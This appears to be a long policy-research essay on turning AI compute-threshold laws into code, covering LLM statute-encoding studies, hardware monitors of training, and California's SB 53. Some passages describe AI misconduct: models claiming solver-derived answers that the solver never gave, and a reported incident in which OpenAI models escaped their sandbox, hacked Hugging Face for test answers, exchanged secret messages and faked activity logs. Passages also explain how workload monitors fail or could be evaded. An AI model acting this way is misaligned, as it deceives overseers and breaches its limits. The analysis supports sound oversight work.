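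The four-to-four count is weak evidence of what the law means, because each model produced only one encoding and models trained on much of the same text do not give independent readings. The useful result is the question that the case isolates, but even that needs some care. The story leaves out whether the police acquired their data lawfully, and the stricter reading depends on that fact. Vernie and Grabmair did not test how faithfully the stories reflect the logical patterns behind them.

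Another case exposed a plain encoding error. EU consumer law can treat a contract term as unfair if it was not individually negotiated, and a supplier who claims that a standard term was negotiated must prove it. Kimi's encoding counted a term as not negotiated only if the supplier had drafted it in advance *and* failed to prove negotiation. Claude's and GLM's encodings required only one of these conditions, which Vernie and Grabmair consider correct. But GLM and Kimi both mistakenly treated drafting in advance as the definition of a non-negotiated term, when the directive gives it only as one case in which a term always counts as non-negotiated. The solver could not detect this mistake because the two encodings agreed on it.

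The method can also miss disagreements about compute thresholds. Two encodings of California's law might both contain the condition "trained with more than 10^26 operations", which the comparison would treat as a single fact on which they agree. The encodings could still classify the same model differently if only one programmer counts the operations used to generate synthetic data. To find that disagreement, the programmers would have to write out both sums and compare them. Z3, the solver Vernie and Grabmair used, can handle arithmetic, so it could then find a model that is above the threshold on one count and below it on the other.

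### Code that runs and states the wrong rule

Other researchers have compared AI models' encodings with a correct answer or a substitute for one. In an early and very small test in January 2024, Wiles gave GPT-4 four English rules to translate into Wolfram Language, a programming language for symbolic calculation. Wiles accepted all four translations and discovered only when preparing the 2026 paper that three of them encoded the wrong rule.

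The first rule was that people who are blond or not wearing a tie must leave the room. GPT-4's program told everyone to leave. That was the right answer in three of the four tests, so the results looked correct, and Wiles overlooked the fourth, in which the program wrongly told a woman who wore a tie and was not blond to leave.

Another rule required a secretary to write down any action that a manager was obliged to perform. The program checked whether the action was on a list of obligations, but not whether the person was a manager. In a comment beside one test, GPT-4 had written that there should be no obligation because Dave was not a manager. The program produced an obligation anyway. GPT-4 did not point out the error, and Wiles did not notice it.

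The last rule required a satellite to stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. GPT-4 connected the rule to live orbital data but measured distance along the Earth's surface, so it would have calculated a distance of zero for a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station.

One session with a model that is now nearly three years old cannot show how often current models fail. The kind of failure still matters because these errors produce no warning. When GPT-4 invented a function that did not exist, the program would not run, so Wiles knew at once. When a program runs and gives plausible answers, people may stop checking it.

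### Tax forms and unseen returns

Current models can do far more. In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had several models translate 26 American federal and state tax forms into Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The model wrote a separate function for each calculated box, using the official instructions. The complete program had more than 10,000 lines.

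The researchers ran the code on sample returns from OpenTaxSolver, an open-source tax program, and had the model fix the mistakes. In ordinary self-debugging, the model revised its program after seeing the results. In the researchers' own method, the system found the individual boxes with wrong values and had the model rewrite only those. They then scored the finished code on separate returns, written by accountants, that the models had never seen. For the 2025 tax year, the share of returns with every box correct was:

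| Model | Single attempt | Self-debugging | Box-by-box repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium effort) | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When GPT-6 filled in the returns without writing a program, it got 38 percent right, or 66 percent with web search. These may not be the same returns used to test the programs, since the program scores come in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests 40 returns, and the scores without a program come in steps of 2, which suggests 50. The gap between the scores is still large enough that writing code probably helped.

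An error in one box can make many tax returns wrong. For the 2024 tax year, GPT-5.5 with box-by-box repair calculated 91 percent of boxes correctly but only 35 percent of returns. It had misread the line that calculates the refund, so it got the return wrong for everyone who was owed one. In an AI law, a mistake in the compute total would have a similar effect, because most of the later duties depend on it.

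The 51 test returns for 2024 reached 73 percent of the program's branches, the alternative routes it can take depending on the facts, so a program with a perfect score could still have errors in the other branches. The forms are also easier to encode than most law. Han and colleagues chose them because the tax authority has already done much of the interpretation by turning the statute into instructions for ordinary taxpayers.

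### Permits, housing benefits and data breaches

The results are weaker where a model has to start from the legal text. David Graus's *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* uses 95 programs behind a Dutch government website that tells people whether they need a permit for activities such as installing a wind turbine. GPT-5.1 wrote its own versions from the relevant articles. Even when it also had a list of the inputs and outputs each program should have, its versions gave the official result on only 51 to 53 percent of test inputs, averaged over the 58 programs that Graus could test. For a third of the programs, the best of five attempts matched the official version completely.

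These figures are probably harsh. The tests weighted every combination of inputs equally, however unlikely, and many of the official programs contained a placeholder permanently set to "false", which nobody could have worked out from the law. GPT-5.1 also had no chance to run and fix its code.

As in Vernie and Grabmair's study, structural similarity was a poor predictor of whether two programs gave the same answers. One program for wind-turbine noise scored 0.85 out of 1 for structural similarity to the official version but gave the same answer on only 30 percent of inputs. A program for alarm systems gave the same answer on every input but scored only 0.37, because GPT-5.1 had left out checks that could never affect the result.

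This is a problem for experiments that measure only resemblance. *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025) collected 591 French provisions with their published Catala code and tested models on 89 of them. GPT-4.1 had probably never seen Catala. Without examples, 2 percent of its output was valid Catala, but with 16 examples in the prompt, 89 percent was. The best of the smaller models trained on the collection reached 93 percent.

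Valid code can still encode the wrong rule, and Pietromatera and Holzenberger did not run the generated code on cases. Their other scores measure how closely the output resembles the published version. One output lost marks for writing "up to 30 April" where the published version had "before 1 May". Another gave the correct amount but kept it in force until the end of December 2023, three months too long. The models invented several such dates, often because the correct ones did not appear in the provision. One output dropped an exception that the French text introduced with "sauf", meaning "except".

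Exceptions were also hard to encode in American law. In *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (Singhal and Breaux, 2025), GPT-4o translated state laws on data breaches into Python code that recorded each paragraph's rules, conditions, exceptions and cross-references. The code passed about 89 percent of the researchers' checks, but GPT-4o got every element of a paragraph right only 40 percent of the time on the first attempt, and 62 percent within three attempts. It did worst on exemptions, references and the relationships between rules. Code for a paragraph can therefore pass nearly all of its checks and still omit the link that makes one rule an exception to another, and that link may determine whether a company has to notify its customers.

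### When a model answers in the solver's place

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a solver can fix the problem of unreliable reasoning by doing the logic, so that the model only has to translate the text. Five models had to decide whether a clause from a confidentiality agreement implied a statement, contradicted it or did neither. They first translated the clause and the statement into formal logic. In one version of the test, the Z3 solver then worked out the answer. In the other, the model was supposed to run the solver and report the result.

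| Model | Answer reported by the model | Answer from Z3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0% correct | 74.5% correct |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6% | 42.1% |

When the solver used their translations, two of the models scored below the 48 percent that always answering "neither" would have achieved. The models' own answers were more accurate, but often did not come from the solver. Wang and colleagues found that the models gave a definite answer as if the logic supported it when the solver had returned "neither", at rates from about 15 percent for GPT-OSS to more than 50 percent for Qwen. In a compliance system, this would be a serious fault even where the answer was right, because the record would contain a formal derivation that never took place.

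The models had usually filled a gap in the text with an assumption. For example, one clause covered all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed", and the question was whether confidential information may include information conveyed verbally. Wang and colleagues count "neither" as the correct answer because the clause never states that speech is a form of disclosure, although most lawyers would say yes.

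Relabelling 400 examples from an existing collection under this strict standard changed 109 of the answers. Two trained annotators agreed on only 81 percent of the labels, and most of their disagreements were over whether a conclusion needed an unstated assumption. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with one strict view of what a text implies. A lawyer encoding a statute has to make some such assumptions, but can at least write them down for others to challenge.

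### Agreement, references and test cases

These experiments judge an encoding in three ways, and each can miss errors that another would catch.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare independent encodings | Where the text or the encoders leave room for different answers | Mistakes that all the encoders share |
| Compare with an expert's encoding | Departures from that expert's reading | Mistakes by the expert; other reasonable readings count as errors |
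| Run test cases with known answers | Wrong answers in those cases | Anything in a branch that no case reaches |

Agreement between encoders is reassuring only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose two encoders each give the wrong answer in 10 percent of yes-or-no cases. If their errors are independent, they will agree on a wrong answer in just 1 percent of cases, and comparing their answers will expose most of the mistakes. If they learned the same misreading from the same commentary, they could agree every time and still be wrong in 10 percent of cases. AI models trained on much of the same text are likely to fall somewhere in between, but nobody has measured how much their errors overlap.

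For an AI law with few decided cases, the methods would work best together. Several models could encode the provision, a solver could list their disagreements, and a lawyer could decide each one. The lawyer's decisions would then become tests for later versions of the code. Someone would still have to read the encodings to find mistakes the models share.

Mathematicians use a stronger check: they write proofs in languages such as Lean, where a computer verifies every step, so nobody has to trust the person or AI model that wrote the proof. Han and colleagues used this technique to compare 50 boxes from Claude Opus 5.5's tax program with the reference version. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, found Lean proofs that 43 of them always give the same result, and inputs on which the other seven differed. In one of the seven, Claude Opus 5.5 had left a colon out of a label, so the program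 for a Virginia form could not find the spouse's date of birth and never counted the spouse as over 65.

Six of the seven differences were the model's mistakes. The seventh came from an error in the reference program, which gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of $200,000. Lean could show that the two programs differed, but the researchers had to read the tax instructions to find out which was wrong. If both programs had used $400,000, Lean would have accepted a proof that they were equivalent.

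A proof checker works because the assumptions, steps and conclusion are all written in a formal language. A statute is not, so a computer cannot check the code against it. Mathematicians have a smaller version of this problem, because someone has to confirm that the formal statement of a theorem matches what they meant. That statement is often a few lines long, while the proof may run to thousands. In an encoded law, every line is part of the statement, so a person has to check all of it against the text.

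## Measurements of whether hardware can recognise a training run

A program that applies the 10^26 rule needs a count of operations, which developers currently supply. To get the count from chips or data centres instead, someone would have to meter the chips' activity, classify it as training or something else, sign the record so that others can trust it, add up the records across chips and months, and compare the total with the threshold.

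### What exists at each step

| Step | Built | Prototype | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter activity | Cloud companies' billing records; activity counters in Nvidia's H100 chip | External sensors that record a chip's current | Counters that the chip's owner cannot alter |
| Classify the workload | Software that sorts jobs for cooperative customers | Classifiers that recognise training on one to eight chips | The same for thousands of chips |
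| Sign the record | Signed reports on a single H100's firmware | – | Signed totals for a whole cluster |
| Add up the records | Each cloud company's own totals | Protocols for re-running samples of a declared training run | Accounts covering every company's chips |
| Compare with the threshold | A line of ordinary code | – | Chips that stop at a licensed total |

The H100's counters already record floating-point operations, instructions and data traffic, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter that has to withstand a dishonest owner. One proposed alternative would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or half a percent. Nobody has built a working version. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four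 years for development, and four more years before enough chips had such mechanisms. A project that began now would finish between 2032 and 2034.

Signing is further along, since each H100 leaves the factory with a secret key that it can use to sign a report about its own firmware. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that the protected mode behind these reports did not yet support work spread over several chips, while a frontier run uses thousands. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests encrypting the links between chips, which could help to prove which chips worked together. The unsolved problems it lists include tampering by states, leaks of trade secrets and the many different ways developers connect their chips.

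Baker, Kulp and colleagues call the adding-up step compute accounting in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The operator declares its jobs, inspectors re-run samples on machines that both sides trust, and electricity meters help show how many chip-hours the data centre used. The inspectors then check whether the chip-hours that the declared jobs don't account for would be enough for a forbidden run.

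Suppose a data centre runs 100,000 H100s for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours. A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 56 million chip-hours at half the chips' peak speed. Once inspectors have confirmed what the chips were doing for a little over 160 million chip-hours, about three quarters of the total, too few remain for an undeclared run of that size.

Such accounts cover only the chips that inspectors know about. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. A cluster of 16,000 chips would be less than half a percent of the 4.5 million left untraced, and could perform 10^26 operations in about six months.

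### How average speed moves the legal date

That estimate of six months depends on utilisation, the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve on average. An H100's published peak for 16-bit numbers is 989 trillion operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation, 16,000 of them perform

16,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 6.33 × 10^18

operations per second, and

10^26 ÷ (6.33 × 10^18) ≈ 1.58 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 183 days

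| Utilisation | Days to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|
| 30% | 244 |
| 40% | 183 |
| 50% | 146 |

All three values are plausible. Baker and colleagues report that developers commonly achieve around 50 percent in training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses 40 percent as an illustration. An inspector who assumed 50 percent when the true figure was 30 would expect the developer's report more than three months too early. Even a meter that read 5 percent low would delay the legal trigger by nearly ten days.

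Inspectors cannot avoid this by choosing a cautious utilisation figure. If they assume high utilisation, an honest operator with inefficient software will appear to have performed operations it cannot explain, while assuming low utilisation leaves room for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best utilisation achievable in practice, then helping operators to reach it.

Even a perfect counter would include the repeated operations that the EU's count leaves out. If these add a third to the work of the 16,000 chips, and useful utilisation is 40 percent, the counter will pass 10^26 on day 137, but the EU's count won't reach it until day 183. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, repeated operations add as much as half. The program therefore also needs data on how much work the chips repeated.

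### Converting electricity into operations

An external power meter avoids the need to trust the chip, but the energy used per operation varies too much for a data centre's electricity consumption to give a good upper limit on how much computing it could have done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements from 0.786 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. Most of this 25-fold range came from the number format. The values being multiplied changed the energy by a factor of almost two, and where the chip stored them had very little effect.

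They then calculated an upper bound on the undeclared work that a perfect power meter could not rule out, even if inspectors had already confirmed that the declared work took place. They expressed it as a fraction of the chip's full-speed output in the declared format. The bound was 1.16, which exceeds 1 because the undeclared work might use 8-bit whole-number operations, which an A100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit floating-point ones. If that work also used 16-bit floating-point numbers, the bound fell to 0.66. In the most favourable case, where inspectors could re-run the declared work under known operating conditions, it was 0.059.

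At full speed, 16,000 H100s could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 183 days. If the A100 fractions applied to them, a meter alone could fail to rule out an undeclared run of up to 2.9 × 10^26 operations, nearly three times the American threshold. In the most favourable case, that figure would fall to about 1.5 × 10^25, which is low enough to rule out an undeclared run above the American threshold but not one above the EU's.

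### Signs of training in power and current

Identifying the type of work a chip is doing is a separate task from measuring the amount. Inference uses only a forward pass, while each step of training adds a backward pass and an update to the model's parameters. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, which causes a distinctive change in the chip's current. This change is the easiest sign of training to recognise.

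In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including for models that were new to it.

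*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that detects training from nine measurements Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use, taken once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine chip models, the classifier separated training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, and it wrongly labelled 3.06 percent of the other work as training. A classifier developed on one data-centre chip was usually more than 90 percent accurate on another, but one developed on a consumer chip often did worse than guessing. The operator's own software reads these measurements, so a regulator could rely on them only if the hardware prevented false readings.

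The evidence for whole data centres comes from simulation. Large training runs alternate between calculation, which uses a lot of power, and communication between chips, which uses less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software designed to find this rhythm even as it speeds up and slows down. The software detected at least 96 percent of simulated training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Other work with a similar cycle also triggers it, because it detects the rhythm rather than training itself.

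Large runs may be harder to recognise than these results suggest. Scher and Thiergart put the time per training step for Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, at 6.2 seconds. A five-second recording could miss the update, and the simulation searched only for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. A slow step may contain faster cycles, but neither study tested a real run of that size. A determined operator may also disguise its workloads, and accuracy on undisguised work is a poor guide to how well these methods would recognise disguised work.

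### Checking current against a declaration

A regulator could instead check whether a chip is doing what its operator declared. This requires only recordings of permitted work, not examples of forbidden work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) tested the idea on one H200. A probe on the chip's supply cable recorded 23.4 hours of current over 62 runs. All the AI work came from one small model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and idling.

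Software divided the recordings into five-second windows and computed 25 features of each that did not depend on the strength of the current. It learned what declared work looked like from one set of recordings, then scored each later window by how unusual it was. Kimpson used a separate set of declared recordings to set the alarm threshold at the score that 95 percent of those windows fell below. An alarm began only when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

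| Workload | Windows above the threshold |
|---|---|
| Training | At least 99.9% |
| Undeclared non-AI work | 100% |
| Generating text | 0.6% |
| Reading prompts | 0.6%, in a recording that the software had learned from |
| Idling | 0.1% |

During a day of testing, the system detected all 188 scored episodes of training interspersed with the declared inference, typically within three seconds. But declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68 and undeclared ones between 0.66 and 0.71, so the two ranges overlapped slightly.

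These results depended heavily on the reference, meaning the two sets of declared recordings. Kimpson repeated the test with parts of it missing:

| Recordings used for learning | Recordings used for the threshold | 188 training episodes | Declared idling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, prompts, idling | Text, idling | All detected | One alarm in 8.35 hours |
| Text only | Text only | 164 began with the alarm already on | In alarm 99.97% of the time |
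| Text only | Text, idling | All missed | No alarms |

When the reference recordings contained only text generation, the system flagged idling as suspicious, an error inspectors would soon notice. Adding idling to the threshold recordings alone was worse. The software had never learned what idling looked like, so it gave those windows high scores, which pushed the threshold above the scores for training. The monitor then raised no alarm whatever the chip did, and an inspector could easily have mistaken this for compliance. Training in either set of reference recordings can cause the same failure, so inspectors have to know what the chip was doing during those recordings.

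Running known training is a good way to test a monitor that raises few or no flags. The working version flagged all of the training, while the silent version flagged 0.17 percent. Passing this test does not guarantee that a monitor will detect every kind of training. The references a monitor uses for comparison also go out of date. In a smaller experiment, a monitor using references from about four minutes of a single run flagged 29 percent of text generation recorded on other days.

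The study is strong evidence that measurements of electrical current can distinguish a few known workloads on one chip. But at 40 percent utilisation, one such chip would need about 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, so the legal test always concerns many chips together. A data centre serving dozens of models to changing numbers of customers would also need a far larger reference, and Kimpson did not test how well the method works with one.

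### Many windows, many false alarms

A day contains 17,280 five-second windows, so at a false-alarm rate of 0.6 percent, one chip generating text all day would exceed the threshold about 100 times, and 16,000 chips would exceed it about 1.7 million times. If the errors were independent and the windows did not overlap, requiring three of five windows to exceed the threshold would reduce the total to about 350 false alarms a day across all the chips. Inspectors would still have to investigate these.

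In practice, errors are not independent. Kimpson found that every text-generation window above the threshold was the first in its run, so the number of false alarms may depend mostly on how often chips start new jobs. The monitor raised no false alarms in just under half an hour of declared text generation, but a test that short is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about six an hour for each chip.

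### Limiting bandwidth instead

Restricting communication between chips might make it unnecessary to recognise training. Large models are usually trained by groups of chips that work on different data and regularly exchange gradients, the corrections each group has calculated for the model's parameters. Groups running inference need to exchange little more than the text going in and out. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into pods of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without seeing any code.

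Scher and Thiergart base their example on Llama 3.1 405B. Its 405 billion gradients, at two bytes each, come to about 810 gigabytes. Sending these every 6.2 seconds takes 131 gigabytes per second in each direction, while a pod doing inference needs about 85 kilobytes per second for text. They allow for a 10,000-fold saving from newer training methods, which exchange gradients less often and compress them. This reduces the training requirement to about 13 megabytes per second. Their illustrative limit is 125 kilobytes per second, which is enough for text inference but only about a hundredth of the reduced training requirement.

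A pod could still train a model by itself, but at the speed and utilisation used above, 128 chips would take about 63 years to reach 10^26 operations. If the limit held, it would work well against training runs of that size.

It would also interfere with lawful work. Loading the Llama model into a pod would take 75 days under the limit, so inspectors would have to allow a fast connection, perhaps once every 48 hours. Services that generate images or video might need more bandwidth than the limit allows. A pod could also spend months generating synthetic data for a later training run without exceeding the limit, although the EU may count those operations towards that run. It is easier to check whether chips can exchange data quickly than whether they are training, but using the first as a legal test for the second introduces proxy errors in both directions.

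Scher and Thiergart think that suitable networking equipment could be ready in under two years. But Ansari rates limits built into the chips themselves as speculative, and notes that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Setting the right bandwidth limit is also hard. An earlier proposal that Ansari describes would have allowed almost 1 gigabyte per second between pods, about 76 times what Scher and Thiergart think an efficient training run might need.

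Even so, of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five include bandwidth limits, four include external sensors, and three include re-running declared work. Seven include on-site inspections, which need no new technology.

### When training looks like inference

All these classifiers treat training and inference as different activities. Reinforcement learning combines the two, because the model generates its attempts using only forward passes, which is inference on the hardware.

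Suppose a reinforcement-learning run uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations, 9 × 10^25 of them to produce attempts. A classifier that labelled every second of chip activity correctly would record only the other 3 × 10^25 as training, well below the American threshold. But all three state laws count reinforcement learning, and the attempts are arguably part of it. The program would receive the wrong total even from a correct classifier, because the legal category is wider than the physical one.

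Inference can resemble training too. When a model reads a long prompt, the chip processes many words at once and works close to its arithmetic limit, much as it does in training. The speed of generating an answer word by word depends more on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory. Kimpson built a classifier to Gargiulo and Kulp's published design, and it labelled every window of prompt-reading as training. A version that had also learned from examples of similar prompt-reading made this mistake in 4 percent of windows. A company that uses a model to analyse millions of long documents could therefore trigger alarms without changing any of the model's parameters, depending on which examples the classifier had learned from.

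Developers are also shifting work from parameter updates to other kinds of computation. Ansari notes that a model can perform better if it does more computing each time it answers a question, which moves some of the work of improving performance from training to use. Scher and Thiergart expect that generating synthetic data could come to account for most of the cost of training. If so, recognising parameter updates would identify a shrinking share of the computation that improves models.

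### Which parts of the definition chips can observe

| Part of the legal test | What hardware can record | What a regulator would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Number of operations | Everything the chip executes | Data on repeated and failed work, if the law excludes it |
| Floating-point or whole-number arithmetic | The format, if the chip has suitable counters | Trust in those counters |
| Training or inference | Signs of parameter updates | Job records that connect a model's attempts to its updates |
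| One model trained at several sites | Each site's share of the work | Combined records, and saved copies showing how the model developed |
| Who the developer is | Which chips did the work | Ownership records and contracts |
| Purpose of a computation | Nothing direct | Plans, emails and testimony |
| Later use of outputs | Nothing at the time | A log connecting each output to later training runs |

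Pooling records from several sites would work only if every record included an identifier for the model. The identifier would have to stay the same when a developer saved the model, moved it and continued training elsewhere, so somebody would need to check that the second site had started from the first site's copy.

Purpose and later use are harder to determine because the chip does not contain the necessary facts. One of Kimpson's test runs performed the calculations of training but discarded every update, so the model did not change. The monitor flagged every window of that run, just as it did for real training. An inspector would have had to compare the saved parameters from before and after the run to find out whether anyone had trained a model.

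## How compute thresholds have worked in practice

Even if a regulator had an exact operation count for every training run, the thresholds could still pick out the wrong models, which would be a proxy error. Until 2026, most evidence on this came from forecasts.

### The case for a first filter

In an influential early paper, *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is a useful first filter because it tends to rise with the model's capabilities. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it more easily than most other properties of a model. In their scheme, exceeding the threshold leads to notification and closer scrutiny, such as tests of the model. They thought the results of that scrutiny, not the amount of compute, should guide which safety measures a developer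 must take. They also wanted regulators to update the thresholds and add other metrics over time.

Early forecasters worried mainly that fixed thresholds would soon cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. Epoch AI projected about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. It concluded that regulators would have to cope with many models or keep raising the threshold.

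Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, which would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. By their median forecast, it would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year. It would be much harder to encode, though, because a developer could not tell whether its model was covered without knowing the size of a competitor's training run, which is secret. If the largest run to date used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and a developer planning a run of 10^26 would be covered. If a rival then finished a run of 2 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26 and the same plan would fall outside it.

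### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's chief science officer gave evidence of the opposite problem on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that many had used considerably fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification from the company that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

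Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that rules starting at 10^26 can miss powerful models. He added that since June the company has proposed 10^25 as the threshold for large developers.

Despite the disclosure, California's law, SB 53, may still cover Anthropic. As a commenter on backslashN's post observes, the disclosure is consistent with the largest Claude models using more than 10^26 operations, and a single such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But some duties apply to each model separately. For example, a developer that trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and a later, better one with 7 × 10^25 has to publish a transparency report when it releases the first but not the second.

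This is a proxy error by SB 53's own standard. According to the California Department of Technology, the law requires the department to recommend updates every year so that "frontier model" covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The better model in the example is at the frontier but outside the definition, so a program that returned "not a frontier model" would apply the statute correctly and still miss a model the definition is meant to cover.

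Kaplan's statement is limited evidence because it comes from one company, and he gave no total for any particular model and did not explain how Anthropic counted the operations used to generate synthetic data. Outsiders cannot fill these gaps. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, while Brookings underestimated the compute of current models when it described SB 53's threshold as several orders of magnitude above any of them, which would mean the law applied to nobody.

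### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the outside, and used it to reach the open internet. They then attacked Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test.

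Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from that office said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The official meant the law's four-part definition of a critical safety incident, not the compute threshold.

| Kind of incident in SB 53 | The July hack |
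|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and death or injury results | No reported death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises, meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage | No harm on this scale |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results | Loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
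| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The fourth kind is the closest. Mission Local reports that, according to the evaluation group METR, the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. But the clause applies only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion could also be read more narrowly, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Even under that reading, someone would have to judge whether the behavior showed materially greater catastrophic risk, and no program could make that judgment from the logs.

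On the public evidence, the severity conditions and the exclusion for evaluations kept the hack outside the law, not the 10^26 threshold. A reportable incident must also involve a frontier model, so low training compute could have excluded the hack too, but the officials' explanation did not depend on that. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have made the hack reportable.

The legislature had narrowed these conditions on purpose. A September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly records amendments that limited some categories of incident to those causing actual harm, and other amendments that excluded models below the compute threshold. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, contrasted the limit to actual harm with New York's bill, which also covered potential harm. The incident test therefore has a proxy error too. A condition such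 as "someone died" is much easier to check than "this could have been a catastrophe", but it leaves out near misses, which are often the most useful incidents for regulators to learn about.

OpenAI responded by asking California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It wanted the law to cover conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) objected that stricter rules could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over the hack in November, so the company still faced legal action under other law even though the hack fell outside the reporting rule.

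McCandlish also cited a California review, probably *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state released on 18 November. The announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), lists recommendations for wider incident reporting, independent testing during training and a power to order emergency shutdowns. The review also recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. Standards that apply to every company need no compute threshold, so they cannot fail in this way, but they would cover many small companies that the legislature had wanted to spare.

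### If the threshold only triggers scrutiny

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that the thresholds were meant only for deciding who gets a closer look, not for measuring danger. On Heim and Koessler's account, a crude filter is good enough for that initial selection.

This answer works well for models that the filter catches unnecessarily. The developer of a mediocre model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations has to do some paperwork, and the closer look then shows that there is little to worry about. But the answer is poor for risky models below the threshold, because they never get the closer look that would reveal the mistake. Governor Newsom raised a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, saying that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

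A missed model matters less when the law lets officials correct the error. The European Commission can do so by designating individual models that fall below 10^25 operations, but SB 53 has no equivalent provision. The 2025 amendments also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions, so the Department of Technology recommends changes and the legislature decides whether to make them. The department's first report is due on 1 January 2027, and California's register, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no filing as of August 2026.

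### Testing the proposed repairs

SB 53 lists criteria for the department to use in looking for a better definition. Developers should be able to determine early, ideally before training, whether the law covers them. The determination should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify it. These criteria are close to the requirements for a machine-checkable rule, and none of the alternatives meets them all.

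| Trigger | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | Roughly, from the plan | With difficulty | A capable model distilled with 3 × 10^24 operations |
| Revenue above $500 million | Yes | Mostly, from accounts | A well-funded start-up with few sales |
| Spending on computing | Roughly, from the budget | Only with invoices and internal accounts | A capable model that was cheap to train |
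| Capability tests | No | Yes after release; before it, only with access | A model that does worse on the test than it could |
| Pretraining loss | Only as a forecast | Only with access to the unfinished model | A model that improved through reinforcement learning |

#### A lower number

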